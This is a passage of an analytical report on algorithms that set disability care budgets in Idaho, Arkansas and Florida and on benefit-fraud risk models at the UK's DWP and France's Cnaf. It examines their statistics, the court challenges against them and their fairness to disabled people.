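The delay has also affected care providers. In 2022 the state legislature approved extra money for the services that were due to start with the new tool, and the department used it to raise payments to providers of supported living. The Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (January 2026) said the court's orders had sent the department "back to square one" and that the legislature could consider taking the money away. Lawmakers then cut these payments by $21.8 million for the year starting on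 1 July, according to Idaho Capital Sun's *Idaho lawmakers dodged Medicaid expansion repeal* (2026). Together with an earlier cut, this lowered the rates by about 10 per cent. The bill's supporters said rates would still be 33 per cent higher than four years earlier. Jodi New, a provider who had used the 2022 increase to raise her staff's pay from $12 to $18 an hour, said any further cuts would probably close her business.

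Idaho might have cut the payments anyway, because its legislature was looking for savings across Medicaid. A guaranteed budget also does little for someone who cannot find a provider.

### Twenty-three groups in Arkansas

Arkansas used to rely more on nurses' judgement. According to *ARChoices*, a client guide from Legal Aid of Arkansas, which sued the state, a nurse would visit each applicant, ask roughly 30 questions and decide how many hours of help to give. In 2013 the Department of Human Services introduced a questionnaire with more than 280 questions, but nurses still decided the hours. In January 2016 the department merged two home-care programmes into ARChoices and began using an algorithm, the Resource Utilization Groups (RUGs), to set the hours.

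The Arkansas algorithm used diagnoses and answers about daily needs to sort each person into one of 23 groups, and everyone in a group received the same weekly hours. ARChoices served about 8,800 people, so the average group would have had more than 380 members. An answer mattered only if it moved the person into another group, whereas in Idaho's formula one different answer could change the budget. People with quite different needs could therefore get the same hours, and a small change in one person's answers could reduce their care by several hours a week.

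Before 2016, people under 65 could receive up to 56 hours of care a week, and older people about 48. Davis reported in *Judge*, a May 2018 news article, that most people under the new system could get fewer than 40. Longer hours were for people who met special criteria, such as being on a breathing machine or being fed intravenously. By November 2016, one person had qualified for the maximum of 81 hours and 158 people for 46. Everyone else assessed received 37 or fewer. Someone who previously had 56 hours would therefore lose 10 if she qualified for 46, and at least 19 if she received 37 or fewer.

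A review by the department in May 2016 found that 47 per cent of people had lost hours, a figure that Legal Aid says the department gave in court. Davis, citing Legal Aid, adds that 43 per cent gained hours and 10 per cent saw no change. Legal Aid converts the 47 per cent to about 4,000 people, which assumes that the review covered nearly the whole programme. But Davis describes the figure as a share of those assessed by May. The department reassessed people once a year and began using the algorithm only in January, so far fewer people may have lost hours by then.

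The department gave no figures for the size of the changes, so it is impossible to tell from the percentages alone whether the programme made a large saving or became more generous. In a hypothetical example from Legal Aid, people who lost hours lost an average of six a week and those who gained hours gained an average of two. Among 100 people, 47 would lose 282 hours in total and 43 would gain 86, so the programme would provide 196 fewer hours a week. If the averages were reversed, it would provide 164 more.

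About 100 people asked Legal Aid for help in a year. Most had been receiving at least 40 hours and had lost 20 to 60 per cent of them. Legal Aid concluded that the most severely disabled people had probably fared worst. The lower limits make this plausible, though people with larger cuts are also more likely to seek legal help.

### Lost data and disputed results

Legal Aid also reports that the department admitted in court documents that it had lost the data it used to set each group's hours. In Idaho, the plaintiffs could see that the number of records fell from 3,512 to 733 and ask what had gone wrong. Without the Arkansas data, nobody could check whether 37 hours was reasonable for the people who received it. The head of the division that ran the programme and his senior staff testified that they could not explain the algorithm and knew of nobody in the department who could.

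During a federal trial in 2016, the department's software and the founder of the RUGs system produced different results for the same client. An agency may have a sound method and still apply it wrongly through faulty software, but one disagreement does not show how many other people were in the wrong group.

The software also reportedly mishandled cerebral palsy and diabetes. Legal Aid's guide lists both conditions among the factors that affect the assessment, so an error in either could plausibly have changed someone's hours. But neither the guide nor the Arkansas Department of Human Services' own history of the dispute mentions such errors. The department's history does not mention the lost data or the 47 per cent figure either, so the evidence for those comes from the plaintiffs' lawyers, who were describing what the department had told a court.

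### Uniform hours or a nurse's judgement

The department mainly argued that it had promised to stop relying on discretion. CMS had approved ARChoices on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool to allocate hours. An algorithm allocates the same hours whenever it receives the same information, whereas two nurses might allocate quite different hours to the same person. It is also harder to call the change simply a cut when 43 per cent of people gained hours, some of whom may have had too few under the old system.

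But a consistent algorithm can still allocate too few hours. If everyone in a group receives 37 hours and half of them need 45, half of them are left short. A nurse might notice something the questionnaire does not cover, such as a daughter who has just moved away and can no longer help at night, but the nurse might also be swayed by how well a family argues its case. An agency could combine the two by having the algorithm suggest the hours and letting a nurse change them if she gives her reasons in writing. If nurses kept raising the hours for the same group, the agency would know to look for a fault in how the algorithm handles that group.

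Seven beneficiaries sued in state court in January 2017, and the following month the court stopped the department from using the algorithm to cut their hours. On 14 May 2018, Judge Wendell Griffen ruled that the department had not given the public proper notice of how significant the change was. He barred it from using RUGs to allocate anyone's hours until it adopted the rule correctly. The department put an emergency rule into effect that Friday, and Griffen blocked that rule too the next Monday.

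Legal Aid's lawyer, Kevin De Liban, said that nurses could decide the hours again. The department replied that this would break the terms of its federal approval, and that without an approved method it could not reassess people or admit new ones. Stopping a harmful tool can therefore hurt people waiting for care, especially if the agency has no replacement ready.

Under Griffen's ruling, the department could still bring back the same algorithm after proper public notice and comment. The department appealed and said it would publish a proposed permanent rule on 4 June. Its history of the case, which it archived in April 2026, omits what it used afterwards.

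Both cases were decided largely on procedure. Griffen ruled on how Arkansas had adopted its algorithm. Winmill examined the data behind Idaho's tool, but he treated its unreliability as a denial of fair process. Neither judge had to determine how much care people needed or how far the software's allocations were from that amount. Answering those questions requires testing the formula against data, as researchers have done with Florida's budget formula.

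## Re-testing a formula in use: Florida's disability budgets

Florida's Agency for Persons with Disabilities pays for support at home and in the community for people with conditions such as autism, cerebral palsy and Down syndrome. Its waiver programme, iBudget Florida, gives each person a yearly sum for services, and a formula called Model 5b calculates the basic amount. A 2025 state law required the agency to contract for a study of the formula and submit a report by 15 November, according to the Florida Senate's final analysis of the bill. The study compared the ten-year-old formula's predictions with recent spending. The Idaho and Arkansas cases produced no such comparison.

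### Choosing 21 variables from 125

*Updated Statistical Models for the Florida APD's iBudget Algorithm* (Niu and Tao, 2015) describes how two Florida State University statisticians built Model 5b to predict what the agency had spent on each person between July 2013 and June 2014. They excluded anyone with less than 12 months of claims, which helped reduce the sample to 25,625 people. About 30,600 people were receiving waiver services at the time, so the sample probably lacked many who had recently joined. More than 20,800 others were on the waiting list and had no waiver spending to analyse.

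The two statisticians considered 125 variables, including age, living setting and answers to the agency's assessment. The assessment covers behaviour and everyday functioning, such as the help a person needs to keep clean or move from a bed to a chair. They chose between models using the Bayesian Information Criterion, a score that improves when a model fits the data more closely and worsens with every variable added. In a sample this size, a variable has to improve the fit by about 10 points to be worth including.

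This method can leave out needs that few people have. For a yes-or-no variable, the improvement is roughly:

(extra cost × √number of people with the need ÷ typical error)²

One of Niu and Tao's early models had a typical error of $17,700. Adding a variable for a need that raised a person's costs by $10,000 a year would improve the model's fit by about 640 points if 2,000 people had the need, but by only about 6 points if 20 people had it. With only 20 people, the formula would probably not include the variable, even though they would need the money just as much.

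The final model has 21 variables for age, living setting and assessed need, and it predicts the square root of spending:

√budget = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₂₁x₂₁

The agency squares the result to get dollars. The statisticians used square roots because a few people's care costs far more than everyone else's, and predictions for expensive care tend to be off by more. Their method assumes errors are about the same size for everyone, which is closer to true after taking square roots.

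Because of the squaring, the same answer also adds more money to a large budget than to a small one. Suppose one person's weights add up to 150 and another's to 250, giving budgets of $22,500 and $62,500. An answer worth 10 more points adds $3,100 to the first budget (160² − 150²) and $5,100 to the second (260² − 250²). Idaho's formula instead added or subtracted a fixed number of dollars for each answer.

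### Three R-squared figures

R-squared measures how closely a formula's predictions match the outcomes:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors ÷ sum of squared differences from the average)

An R-squared of 1 means that every prediction is exact, and 0 means the formula does no better than predicting the average for everyone. R-squared is usually higher on the data used to fit a formula than on new data, where it can fall below zero.

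| Formula and data | R-squared |
|---|---|
| Model 5b on the original data, after removing 9.40% of cases as outliers | 0.7998 |
| Model 5b on 2025 data | 0.2528 |
| Formula re-fitted with everyone included | 0.4931 |

These figures come from the November 2025 study. R-squared can fall this sharply on new data, from 0.7998 to 0.2528, even when a formula still predicts higher costs for people who need more. Suppose three people cost $20,000, $30,000 and $40,000, and a formula predicts $22,000, $30,000 and $38,000. Its R-squared is 0.96. If all prices then rise by half, the same people will cost $30,000, $45,000 and $60,000. The old predictions now have an R-squared of −0.72, although they still put the three people in the right order. Multiplying every prediction by 1.5 would bring R-squared back to 0.96.

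A high R-squared can mislead too. An early model by Niu and Tao used only people's living arrangements, divided into 22 categories, and had an R-squared of 0.59. People in a family home cost an average of $17,965 a year, those living independently or in supported living $28,469, and those in one of the "extensive" levels of residential support $67,544. Many of these categories describe a service the agency was already paying for, so to a large extent the model was predicting high costs for people already in expensive placements.

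The statisticians also had 234 people whose living setting was unclassified, nearly all in group homes. They put them in the same category as people living independently because the two groups' average costs were similar. This makes sense for predicting spending, but people with similar costs can need very different help.

### Removing a tenth of the cases

Niu and Tao defined an outlier as a person whose spending was unusually far from the model's prediction. They divided each prediction error by its expected size and removed the person's record if the result was at least 1.645 or at most −1.645. On a bell curve, 10 per cent of cases fall outside those limits, so the rule would remove about a tenth of the records even if every record were correct and the model were as good as it could be. In practice it removed 9.40 per cent, or about 2,400 people.

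Idaho had discarded many records because they contained obvious errors, whereas an outlier in Florida could be an accurate record of a person whose care cost far more than the formula predicted. Niu and Tao removed outliers because a few extreme cases can shift the weights and make predictions less precise for others. This makes sense for describing typical spending, but the agency also has to set budgets for people with atypical needs.

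Suppose 100 people give the same answers in the assessment. Care for 80 of them costs $40,000 a year each, and care for the other 20 costs $90,000 each because they need someone awake with them at night, a need the formula has no variable for. The average is $50,000. If the analysts remove the 20 as outliers, the average falls to $40,000, which becomes the predicted cost for all 100. The people who need help at night are then $50,000 short instead of $40,000, and the group as a whole gets $1 million less.

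The rule also removes people who spent unusually little, which pushes the weights the other way. If unusually high and low spenders were evenly mixed among people with the same answers, the two effects would largely cancel in the square-root model. The risk is greatest where the high spenders have something in common, such as a rare combination of medical and behavioural needs. An analyst would need to compare the people removed with those who remained, group by group, to see how serious the problem was.

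Removing outliers also makes the formula look more accurate than it is. If the errors follow a bell curve, removing those beyond 1.645 standard deviations reduces their variance (the average squared error) by about 38 per cent. A formula with an R-squared of about 0.71 for everyone would then have an R-squared of 0.80 for the people who remain. This is a rough calculation, since real spending may have more extreme cases than a bell curve.

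### How much of the fall is due to age

The first two figures in the table are therefore not directly comparable. One is the formula's score on the data used to build it, after its worst predictions were removed, and the other is its score on later data. However, the result in the 2025 study was the same whether or not outliers were dropped from the test data, so the low score was not simply due to a few people with very high costs.

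Re-fitting the formula raised R-squared from 0.2528 to 0.4931, recovering 0.24 of the 0.55 that had been lost, or about 44 per cent. That part of the fall was probably due to old weights, which the agency could have updated. If removing outliers had added about 0.09 to the original score, as calculated above, there remains a fall of around 0.22 that new weights for the same variables could not recover.

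Changes in services could explain some of what remains. A general price rise would do little harm after re-fitting, as the example of the three people shows. But if people start to use a service that the assessment has no question about, new weights will not predict who uses it. Payments outside the formula could have a similar effect. In a history of its waivers, the Agency for Persons with Disabilities (2019) reported that requests for additional funding were increasing costs, with the average cost per recipient up 20 per cent in two years. It also said that lawsuits had increased people's spending plans, and a formula based on age, living setting and assessed need cannot predict who will win a lawsuit.

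The study's figures do not show how much each of these causes contributed. Researchers could estimate the effect of prices by recalculating 2025 spending at 2013–14 rates and testing the old formula again. The difference between the two scores would be due mainly to prices, and the rest of the fall would reflect changes in the people, the services or how the agency approved them.

### The $10,000 lost in squaring

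A square-root formula can set budgets too low even when its data are new and complete. Suppose two people give the same answers, but care costs $10,000 for one and $90,000 for the other. The formula averages the square roots of those costs, 100 and 300, to get 200, then squares 200 to give each person a budget of $40,000. The average cost of their care is $50,000.

The missing $10,000 per person is the variance of the square roots. Each root is 100 away from the mean, and 100² is 10,000. In general:

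average cost = (average root)² + variance of the roots

The formula leaves out the last term, so it underpays on average whenever people with the same answers have different costs. If the variance is about the same for everyone, as the method assumes, the average shortfall in dollars is also about the same. A shortfall of $2,500 would be 10 per cent of the cost of care for someone who needs $25,000, but 2.5 per cent for someone who needs $100,000.

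$40,000 is a defensible estimate of the median cost. If the square roots of the costs are spread symmetrically around their mean, about half the people with the same answers will cost more than $40,000 and half will cost less. But a programme that gives everyone the median will not have enough money for the whole group, because the costs above the median exceed it by more, on average, than the others fall below it.

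The usual remedy is to estimate the variance and add it back, but analysts would need to estimate it from all the cases. The outlier rule removes the cases with the largest errors, so an estimate from the remaining cases would be too small, by about 38 per cent if the errors follow a bell curve.

### Replacing the formula with a random forest

The 2025 study recommended replacing Model 5b with a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. A tree divides people by one variable at a time, perhaps first by living setting and then by the help they need to get out of bed, until the groups are small. It then predicts the average outcome for each group. Arkansas's 23 groups worked rather like a single tree. A random forest averages the predictions of many trees, each built from a different random sample of the data.

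A forest can find combinations in the data that a weighted sum misses. For example, help with moving might cost little extra in a group home that always has staff on duty, but a lot for a person who lives alone. Model 5b could account for this only if its designers had included a variable for that combination. A forest can also predict dollars directly, which avoids the loss from squaring. But its predictions are averages of past spending, so they can never exceed the most spent on any one person in its data.

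According to the study, the forest would increase statewide funding by 15.9 per cent. An increase is not surprising if the old formula underpays on average and relies on old prices, but the figure alone does not show how much each contributes or who would gain, since some people's budgets could fall while the total rises. If the legislature provided no more money, the agency would have to cut every amount the forest predicted by about 14 per cent (1 − 1/1.159). People would then get different shares of the same total, which might be fairer but would not end the shortage.

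The forest would also be harder to explain. Niu and Tao listed transparency among the purposes of the budget formula, and anyone with the 21 weights and a calculator can check a Model 5b budget. A random forest has no such list of weights. The agency could run it again with one answer changed and tell the person how much the budget moved, but the effect of that answer may depend on all the others. This is a serious drawback, given that people in the Idaho case had to fight for an explanation of their budgets. Florida could reduce the problem by instead re-fitting the weighted sum with everyone included and correcting it for the loss from squaring, though the sum might then predict less accurately than the forest.

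### Spending limited by earlier budgets

Both models use past spending as the target, so a higher R-squared means only that a model predicts spending better. A 2019 study of a health-care tool raised a similar problem with using past costs to measure illness. Florida's spending data have a further problem because the state's own formula had already limited what people could spend.

The agency began using an earlier formula, based on 2007–08 spending, in May 2011, and by July 2013 all its waiver clients were in iBudget. When Niu and Tao tested that formula's variables on 2013–14 spending, the R-squared was significantly higher than on the 2007–08 data. They took this as a sign that the formula fitted very well, and they may have been right if the agency had improved its assessments or records. But 2013–14 was also the first full year in which everyone had an iBudget, and limiting what people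 receive can make a formula look accurate, as happened when Ruth's hours were cut.

Help from relatives also keeps spending down. Daniel, an invented example, lives with his mother, who gets him up, washes him and wakes when he calls at night. His care costs the agency $18,000 a year, about the average for someone in a family home in 2013–14. If his mother dies and he moves into a group home with extensive support, his care could cost more than $67,000, although his disability has not changed. Such cases appear to be common. According to the agency's 2019 history, 55 per cent of the people who entered the waiver in a crisis in 2017–18 did so because a caregiver could no longer look after them.

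A public programme can reasonably pay less while a relative is willing and able to help. But it would be mistaken to treat $18,000 as the cost of Daniel's needs, or to assume that his mother can keep helping indefinitely.

Unspent money does not mean people have enough care either. In January 2026, *Unspent millions, forgotten children* (Patrick, 2026) reported that nearly $900 million in designated funding was unused while thousands of severely disabled children waited for help. A child without a place in the programme has no spending record, so her needs could not inform Model 5b or the forest.

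Some people's spending may be higher than their needs alone would explain because they had a persistent relative, a good lawyer or an experienced support coordinator (the professional who helps a client arrange services). A fair formula should ignore these advantages, which would lower its R-squared. Neither Model 5b's R-squared of 0.2528 nor a value as high as 0.9 would therefore prove whether the formula treats people fairly. Wright (2015), writing for the Arc of Florida, a disability organisation, suggested a better standard in *Public comments on iBudget Algorithm*. She wrote that one of a formula's main functions is to equalise funding among people with similar needs.

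Testing the formula against that standard requires a measure of need that does not come from past spending. Assessors who had not seen people's budgets could visit a few hundred people chosen at random and plan the support each needs. The agency could then price those plans at current rates and compare the costs with the amounts from Model 5b and the random forest. The sample should include people on the waiting list. Assessors would disagree about some cases, so two should separately assess at least part of the sample. This would be slow and fairly expensive, but it would show how far each model's amounts were from what people needed.

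### Objections and requests for more money

People who work with the programme have questioned its data for years. In December 2014, while the agency was revising the formula, WUSF (2014) reported objections from support coordinators and service providers. Janice Phillips, who chaired an association of support coordination agencies, said that 50 was a critical age. The formula then in use only separated people aged 21 and over from younger people. Other speakers pointed out that the same budget buys more in some places than in others.

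Julie McNabb, who ran a service provider, said that some coordinators did not check whether a client's assessment was accurate. She also thought it was probably a conflict of interest for the agency to run the assessments. Her concern is understandable because the agency has to stay within its budget, but it is not evidence that assessors lowered anyone's score. An outside body could check by repeating a sample of assessments. The 2025 study's R-squared figures cannot show whether scores were lowered, because a formula can predict spending well from answers that are consistently too low.

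In September 2013 the agency defeated a legal challenge to the accuracy of the earlier formula, according to WFSU's *Judge Backs State Disability Agency In Funding, Policy Fight* (2013). Some families liked the programme. Lou Ogburn's 48-year-old daughter had worked at Walmart for 20 years and was about to lose her mentor there. Under iBudget, Ogburn could arrange a temporary job coach without getting the agency's approval far in advance. Letting families decide how to spend a budget has real benefits, but the budget can still be too small.

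The agency can also point out that the formula does not set a person's budget alone. Under the Florida Administrative Code's *Establishment of the iBudget Amount*, the budget is the formula amount plus any approved funding for "significant additional needs", so people can request more if the formula doesn't account for their night care.

According to Disability Rights Florida, an advocacy organisation, if the agency has neither approved nor refused a request after 60 days, the client or her support coordinator must tell it in writing that it has not responded. The agency then has another 20 days before the service is automatically approved. A client could therefore wait 80 days, or longer if nobody sends the notice promptly, so a coordinator who keeps track of the dates can shorten the wait.

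Like a successful appeal in Idaho, additional funding helps only the person who gets it, but it may also affect the next formula. If a woman's budget is $40,000 and the agency approves another $50,000, her spending will be far above the prediction. An analyst who uses Niu and Tao's rule may then remove her from the data as an outlier, and the new formula will set too low a budget for the next person like her. If the analyst keeps her in, the new formula can reflect her needs, but the data still won't show that people who never asked for more money have the same needs.

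### Higher payments to providers in 2026

The budget and legislation that followed in 2026 changed what Florida pays providers. Florida Health Justice Project's *Florida Budget* (2026) lists $205.9 million in Medicaid rate increases for iBudget providers and two other groups in 2026–27. The Florida Legislature's *House Bill No. 5301-E* (2026) requires the agency to pay certain providers at monthly and hourly rates. Neither measure replaces Model 5b with the random forest that the study recommended.

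Higher rates may help people find staff, but they also reduce the hours a fixed budget can buy. A budget of $30,000 a year pays for 1,500 hours of help at $20 an hour, but only about 1,364 at $22. The agency could offset a general 10 per cent rise by adding 10 per cent to every budget. If rates rise faster for some services than for others, it will also have to re-fit the formula's weights, or the people who rely on the services with the largest increases will lose the most hours.

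## Audits of benefit fraud models

The formulas in Idaho, Arkansas and Florida set how much support a disabled person could get. Agencies use other models to choose which claimants to check for fraud or mistakes. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses one, and so does the Cnaf, the French fund that pays family benefits and an allowance for disabled adults. Campaigners and researchers have spent years trying to find out how the two models treat people, and their partial findings differ in what they cover in each country.

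### From past cases to a risk score

To build such a model, an agency takes claims that its staff have already examined, labels each one as sound or not, and trains the model to predict the label. The model then scores every new claim, and staff examine the claims that score highest.

DWP's model scores requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main UK benefit for working-age people on low incomes. An advance is a loan to cover the wait for the first payment, which can take up to six weeks. Currie and Spring (2025), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK*, pieced together how the model works from 51 freedom of information requests. The department trained it on past requests for advances and began using it in May 2022. When a request scores highly, a member of staff decides whether to pay or ask for more information. Staff also receive a random selection of low-scoring requests, without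 knowing which requests scored low.

The random selection matters because a model like this learns from the fraud that staff found, which may differ from the fraud that occurred. If investigators used to check one kind of claimant more than others, they will have found more problems in that group, and the model will flag that group more often.

Even an accurate score can put an unfair burden on disabled people. Nadia, an invented example, has multiple sclerosis that comes and goes. She works shifts when she is well, so her earnings change almost every month, and her brother moves in to look after her when she is ill. She has to report each change. Suppose that every claimant has a 2 per cent chance of making a mistake each time she reports one. Someone with one change a year has a 2 per cent chance of a mistake that year. Someone with 12 changes has a chance of:

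1 − 0.98¹² ≈ 21.5 per cent

Nadia is as careful as anyone else, but a model fitted to past mistakes would associate irregular earnings and a changing household with error. If nothing in her file connects those facts with her illness, an auditor could not tell that she gets extra checks because she is disabled. DWP has piloted models for such facts, including one for self-employed earnings and one for undeclared partners.

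### What a check costs the claimant

Being checked is a burden, so selecting claimants unfairly is an allocational harm even if nobody loses money. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* quotes a man undergoing a Targeted Case Review, in which staff ask people already on Universal Credit to prove that their claims are correct. He said that the department's demands for evidence put him under serious "psychological strain", made worse because nobody explained them. Big Brother Watch expects more than two million people to face such a review by the end of the decade.

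The department estimates that its advances model does claimants much less harm. In its fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), DWP calculates that people whom the model referred and staff approved waited a median of one day, while those whom no control picked out got their money the same day. A median does not show how long the slowest cases took, and this one excludes anyone whom staff refused by mistake. A claimant whose condition makes it hard to use the phone or find documents would probably wait longer than most.

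### What the department tested

The Public Law Project, a legal charity, used freedom of information law to obtain DWP's first analysis of the model in use, dated February 2024. According to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*, the analysis found statistically significant differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality, both in whom the model referred and in what happened to them afterwards. DWP redacted so much that readers could not tell whether the model referred disabled people more or less often than others. The department expected some difference because disabled people are linked to higher Universal Credit payments. Presumably it meant that a fraudster might pretend to be disabled to get more money.

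The figures in the July 2025 assessment cover requests between April 2024 and March 2025 and compare each group with a larger one. In the table, 0.37 means that people in the group were 37 per cent as likely to be referred as those in the comparison group.

| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |
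| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |

The table has no row for disability because too few of the people the model referred had answered the optional equality questions for Universal Credit claimants. The department will use the answers only if at least 70 per cent of the relevant people give one. The first row is based on another question on the claim form, "Do you have any disabilities, illnesses, or ongoing conditions?" The department warns against treating the answers to this question as a measure of disability, since some of the illnesses would not meet the legal definition.

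This is correct in law, but it leaves the department without a test of disability. Big Brother Watch treats reported illness as a proxy for disability, and the 2024 analysis may have done the same when it reported a result for disabled people. This proxy wrongly counts people with minor illnesses as disabled. It also puts disabled people who reported no illness into the comparison group, as a survey that undercounts disabled people would.

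### Few referrals, but mostly wrong ones

The department tests fairness by checking whether groups that are referred more often are also more often referred correctly. People who reported an illness were less likely to be referred, and their referrals were less likely to be correct, so the department judged this a "good" outcome.

That reasoning mixes up two risks. One is the chance that an honest claimant with an illness has to go through a check. Let p be the share of referrals that are correct among people who reported no illness. Compared with them, people who reported one face an unjustified referral at a rate of:

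0.37 × (1 − 0.55p) ÷ (1 − p)

The result is below 1 as long as p is below about 79 per cent. DWP does not publish p, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. It puts fraud and error at no more than £60 million of the £0.8 billion paid in advances, or 7.5 per cent. It also says that high-risk requests prove fraudulent 2.9 times as often as those in a random sample. If 7.5 per cent of the sample were fraudulent, about 22 per cent of referrals would be correct. People who reported an illness would then face an unjustified check about 42 per cent as often as others, so the model would not disadvantage them on this measure.

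On the same estimate, about 88 per cent of the model's referrals of people with an illness would be wrong, compared with 78 per cent for everyone else. The department's test cannot detect this problem, because a model could be wrong about nearly every ill claimant it referred and still pass if it referred few of them.

The estimate is crude because it applies a share of money to a number of requests and uses the top of a range that starts at zero. A referral also counts as "correct" whenever staff refused to pay. If a claimant was too ill to answer questions and staff turned her down, her referral would count as correct.

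The model referred people aged 55 to 65 nearly three times as often as those aged 35 to 44, and was right about them much less often. The department accepted this was a failing and promised to retrain the model. Since disability is more common among the older group, the model might refer disabled 60-year-olds too often even though it rarely refers people with an illness overall. The department did not analyse combinations of characteristics.

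### The department's defence

DWP concluded that there was minimal concern about discrimination. It argued that doing nothing would leave public money open to theft, while checking everyone would delay payments to honest claimants. A person always makes the decision, without seeing a risk score or knowing whether the model sent them the case. Claimants who are refused can ask again, and their main claim is unaffected.

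Hiding the score protects against bias, since staff cannot defer to a number they never see. The argument that the model is necessary is weaker than it was. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, reports a letter to MPs in which the department's most senior official said that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, from about 7,000 refused requests. Other controls had prevented much more. In evidence to the same MPs, Amnesty International argued that DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination" and then used this as an excuse.

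The department had no figures for disabled people as the law defines them, so it based its conclusion about them on the safeguards and on reported illness. This is far from evidence of discrimination, but it gives little reassurance.

### Equal referral rates or equal hit rates

Fairness tests can conflict with each other. Suppose a model sorts claims into two bands. In the high band 40 per cent of claims contain an error, and in the low band 4 per cent do, whether or not the claimant is disabled. The high band includes 150 of 1,000 disabled claimants, perhaps because they report as many changes as Nadia, and 50 of 1,000 other claimants. The recorded error rates are therefore 9.4 per cent for disabled claimants and 5.8 per cent for the others. The agency has enough staff to check 200 claims.

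| Rule | Group | Checked | Errors found | Hit rate | Checked without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the high band | Disabled | 150 | 60 | 40% | 90 |
| Check the high band | Not disabled | 50 | 20 | 40% | 30 |
| Check 100 from each group | Disabled | 100 | 40 | 40% | 60 |
| Check 100 from each group | Not disabled | 100 | 22 | 22% | 78 |

The hit rate is the share of checks that find an error. If the agency checks everyone in the high band, the hit rates are equal, but a disabled person is three times as likely both to be checked and to go through a check that finds no error. If it checks 100 people from each group, the burden of being checked is equal, but the agency has to include low-risk claims to reach 100 other claimants. It then finds 62 errors instead of 80, and its hit rate for other claimants is about half that for disabled people.

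The agency could make both rates equal by checking only 50 high-band claims from each group. It would leave half its staff idle and find 40 errors, and it would catch a smaller share of the errors that disabled people make. In general:

referral rate × hit rate = share of errors found × error rate

When the groups have different error rates, the two terms on the left can match across the groups only if the share of errors found also differs.

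An agency cannot determine by arithmetic which rule is fairer. It might reasonably prefer the first if the errors are deliberate, and the second if they occur because disabled people are required to report more. In that case, it could also make reporting easier, which would reduce the errors.

These figures assume that every recorded error was a real one. Suppose that 15 of the 60 errors found among disabled people were recorded only because the claimant could not send her papers in time. The true hit rate for disabled people in the high band would then be 45 out of 150, or 30 per cent, but the agency would still report 40 per cent for both groups.

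### France and the disabled adults' allowance

The French model could pick out disabled people more directly, because the Cnaf's own records show who receives the disabled adults' allowance. The Syndicat des avocats de France, a lawyers' union, says in *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF* (2026) that the model analyses personal data on more than 32 million people every month. It scores each recipient, and the Cnaf uses the scores to select people for checks.

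La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group, obtained the code of older versions of the model and published its analysis in November 2023. *Algorithme discriminatoire de la CAF*, a written question from an MP in the Assemblée nationale, describes how the model assigned a weight to each fact on a list. The lowest weight was −0.81. If the score came from logistic regression, the usual method for predicting a yes or no, a fact with that weight would multiply the odds of an error by about 0.44 (e^−0.81). Other facts raised the score. According to the AI Incident Database, a 2014 version treated people on the disabled adults' allowance as a higher risk, along with single parents, particularly the recently divorced.

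People on the allowance who also work, as Nadia does, have changing earnings to report. This may be a statistical reason for their higher score, but it would not make the score fair.

The code shows the weight the model gave a fact, but not how many disabled people the fund checked or how many of those checks found anything. The UK evidence, by contrast, gives results for whole groups but no weights. The Cnaf could fill its gap quite easily by comparing check rates and results for people with and without the allowance, though this would still miss disabled people who never obtained the allowance.

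On 15 October 2024, La Quadrature du Net and 14 other organisations, including the disability organisation APF France handicap, took the fund to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. They asked the court to annul an implicit decision by the fund's director, which is a decision the law infers from an authority's silence. According to Amnesty International's *France* (2024), they aim to stop the model altogether. Their case rests on data protection and discrimination law. Ten more organisations joined in January 2026.

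In discussions recorded by Cnaf (2025), the fund's own ethics working group noted a high risk of litigation across Europe and said the fund would have to either justify targeting very rigorously or replace it with random selection. The group thought a debate about random checks would be hard to avoid. But the fund was preparing to introduce a new model in early 2026. The published code predates that model, so it cannot show how the fund scores people on the allowance today.

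Random checks would spread the burden evenly and give an unbiased estimate of how common errors are in each group, but they would be less efficient. If a French model were as good as DWP says its own is, the fund would need 2.9 times as many random checks to find the same number of errors.

### What outsiders cannot examine

DWP fully answered seven of the 51 requests that Currie and Spring studied and partly answered 24. In seven years, it released one audit of bias and no audit of its data matching, which compares claims with other records. Ministers also refused to publish the equality assessment made before the model's launch, saying that publication would make the model less effective against fraud (Parallel Parliament, *Department for Work and Pensions*, 2024).

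Hiding the weights is reasonable, because someone could use them to design a claim that scores low. That reason is much less convincing for group results, because nobody could use the figure of 0.37 to get a false claim past the model. The department published such results itself seven months later.

Private inspection is one alternative, but its value depends on what the inspector asks. The Independent Monitoring Authority, which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, saw classified information about the model and was satisfied that nationality was not one of its risk factors (IMA, 2026). Yet the model referred non-UK nationals more than twice as often as UK nationals, so other facts must have produced the difference. An inspector who only confirmed that disability was not an input would likewise not learn how often the model refers disabled people.

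Auditing one model also misses the other ways agencies choose people to check. DWP told a requester that Targeted Case Reviews used automation but no machine learning. In November, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing an AI model to choose claims for review. In France, police have asked benefit offices to check particular people, and even a perfectly fair score would not protect those people. La Quadrature du Net (2026) went to court, also in November, over the agreements that allow these requests.

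### The law in late 2026

The French case is the most direct legal test of whether an agency may score benefit claimants like this. It was still before the Conseil d'État in February 2026, when the parties who brought it filed La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026). A Dutch court had already stopped a similar programme when it ruled against the SyRI fraud system.

In the UK, a claimant can rely on equality, human rights and data protection law, according to the barristers' magazine *Counsel*. Parliament has given DWP more data through the Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025. JUSTICE, a law reform charity, said in its briefing *Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Bill 2025* that the bill would make banks pass on information about benefit recipients without any suspicion of wrongdoing. Bank data could produce new false alarms about disabled people,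 for instance when a relative keeps money for several family members in one account.

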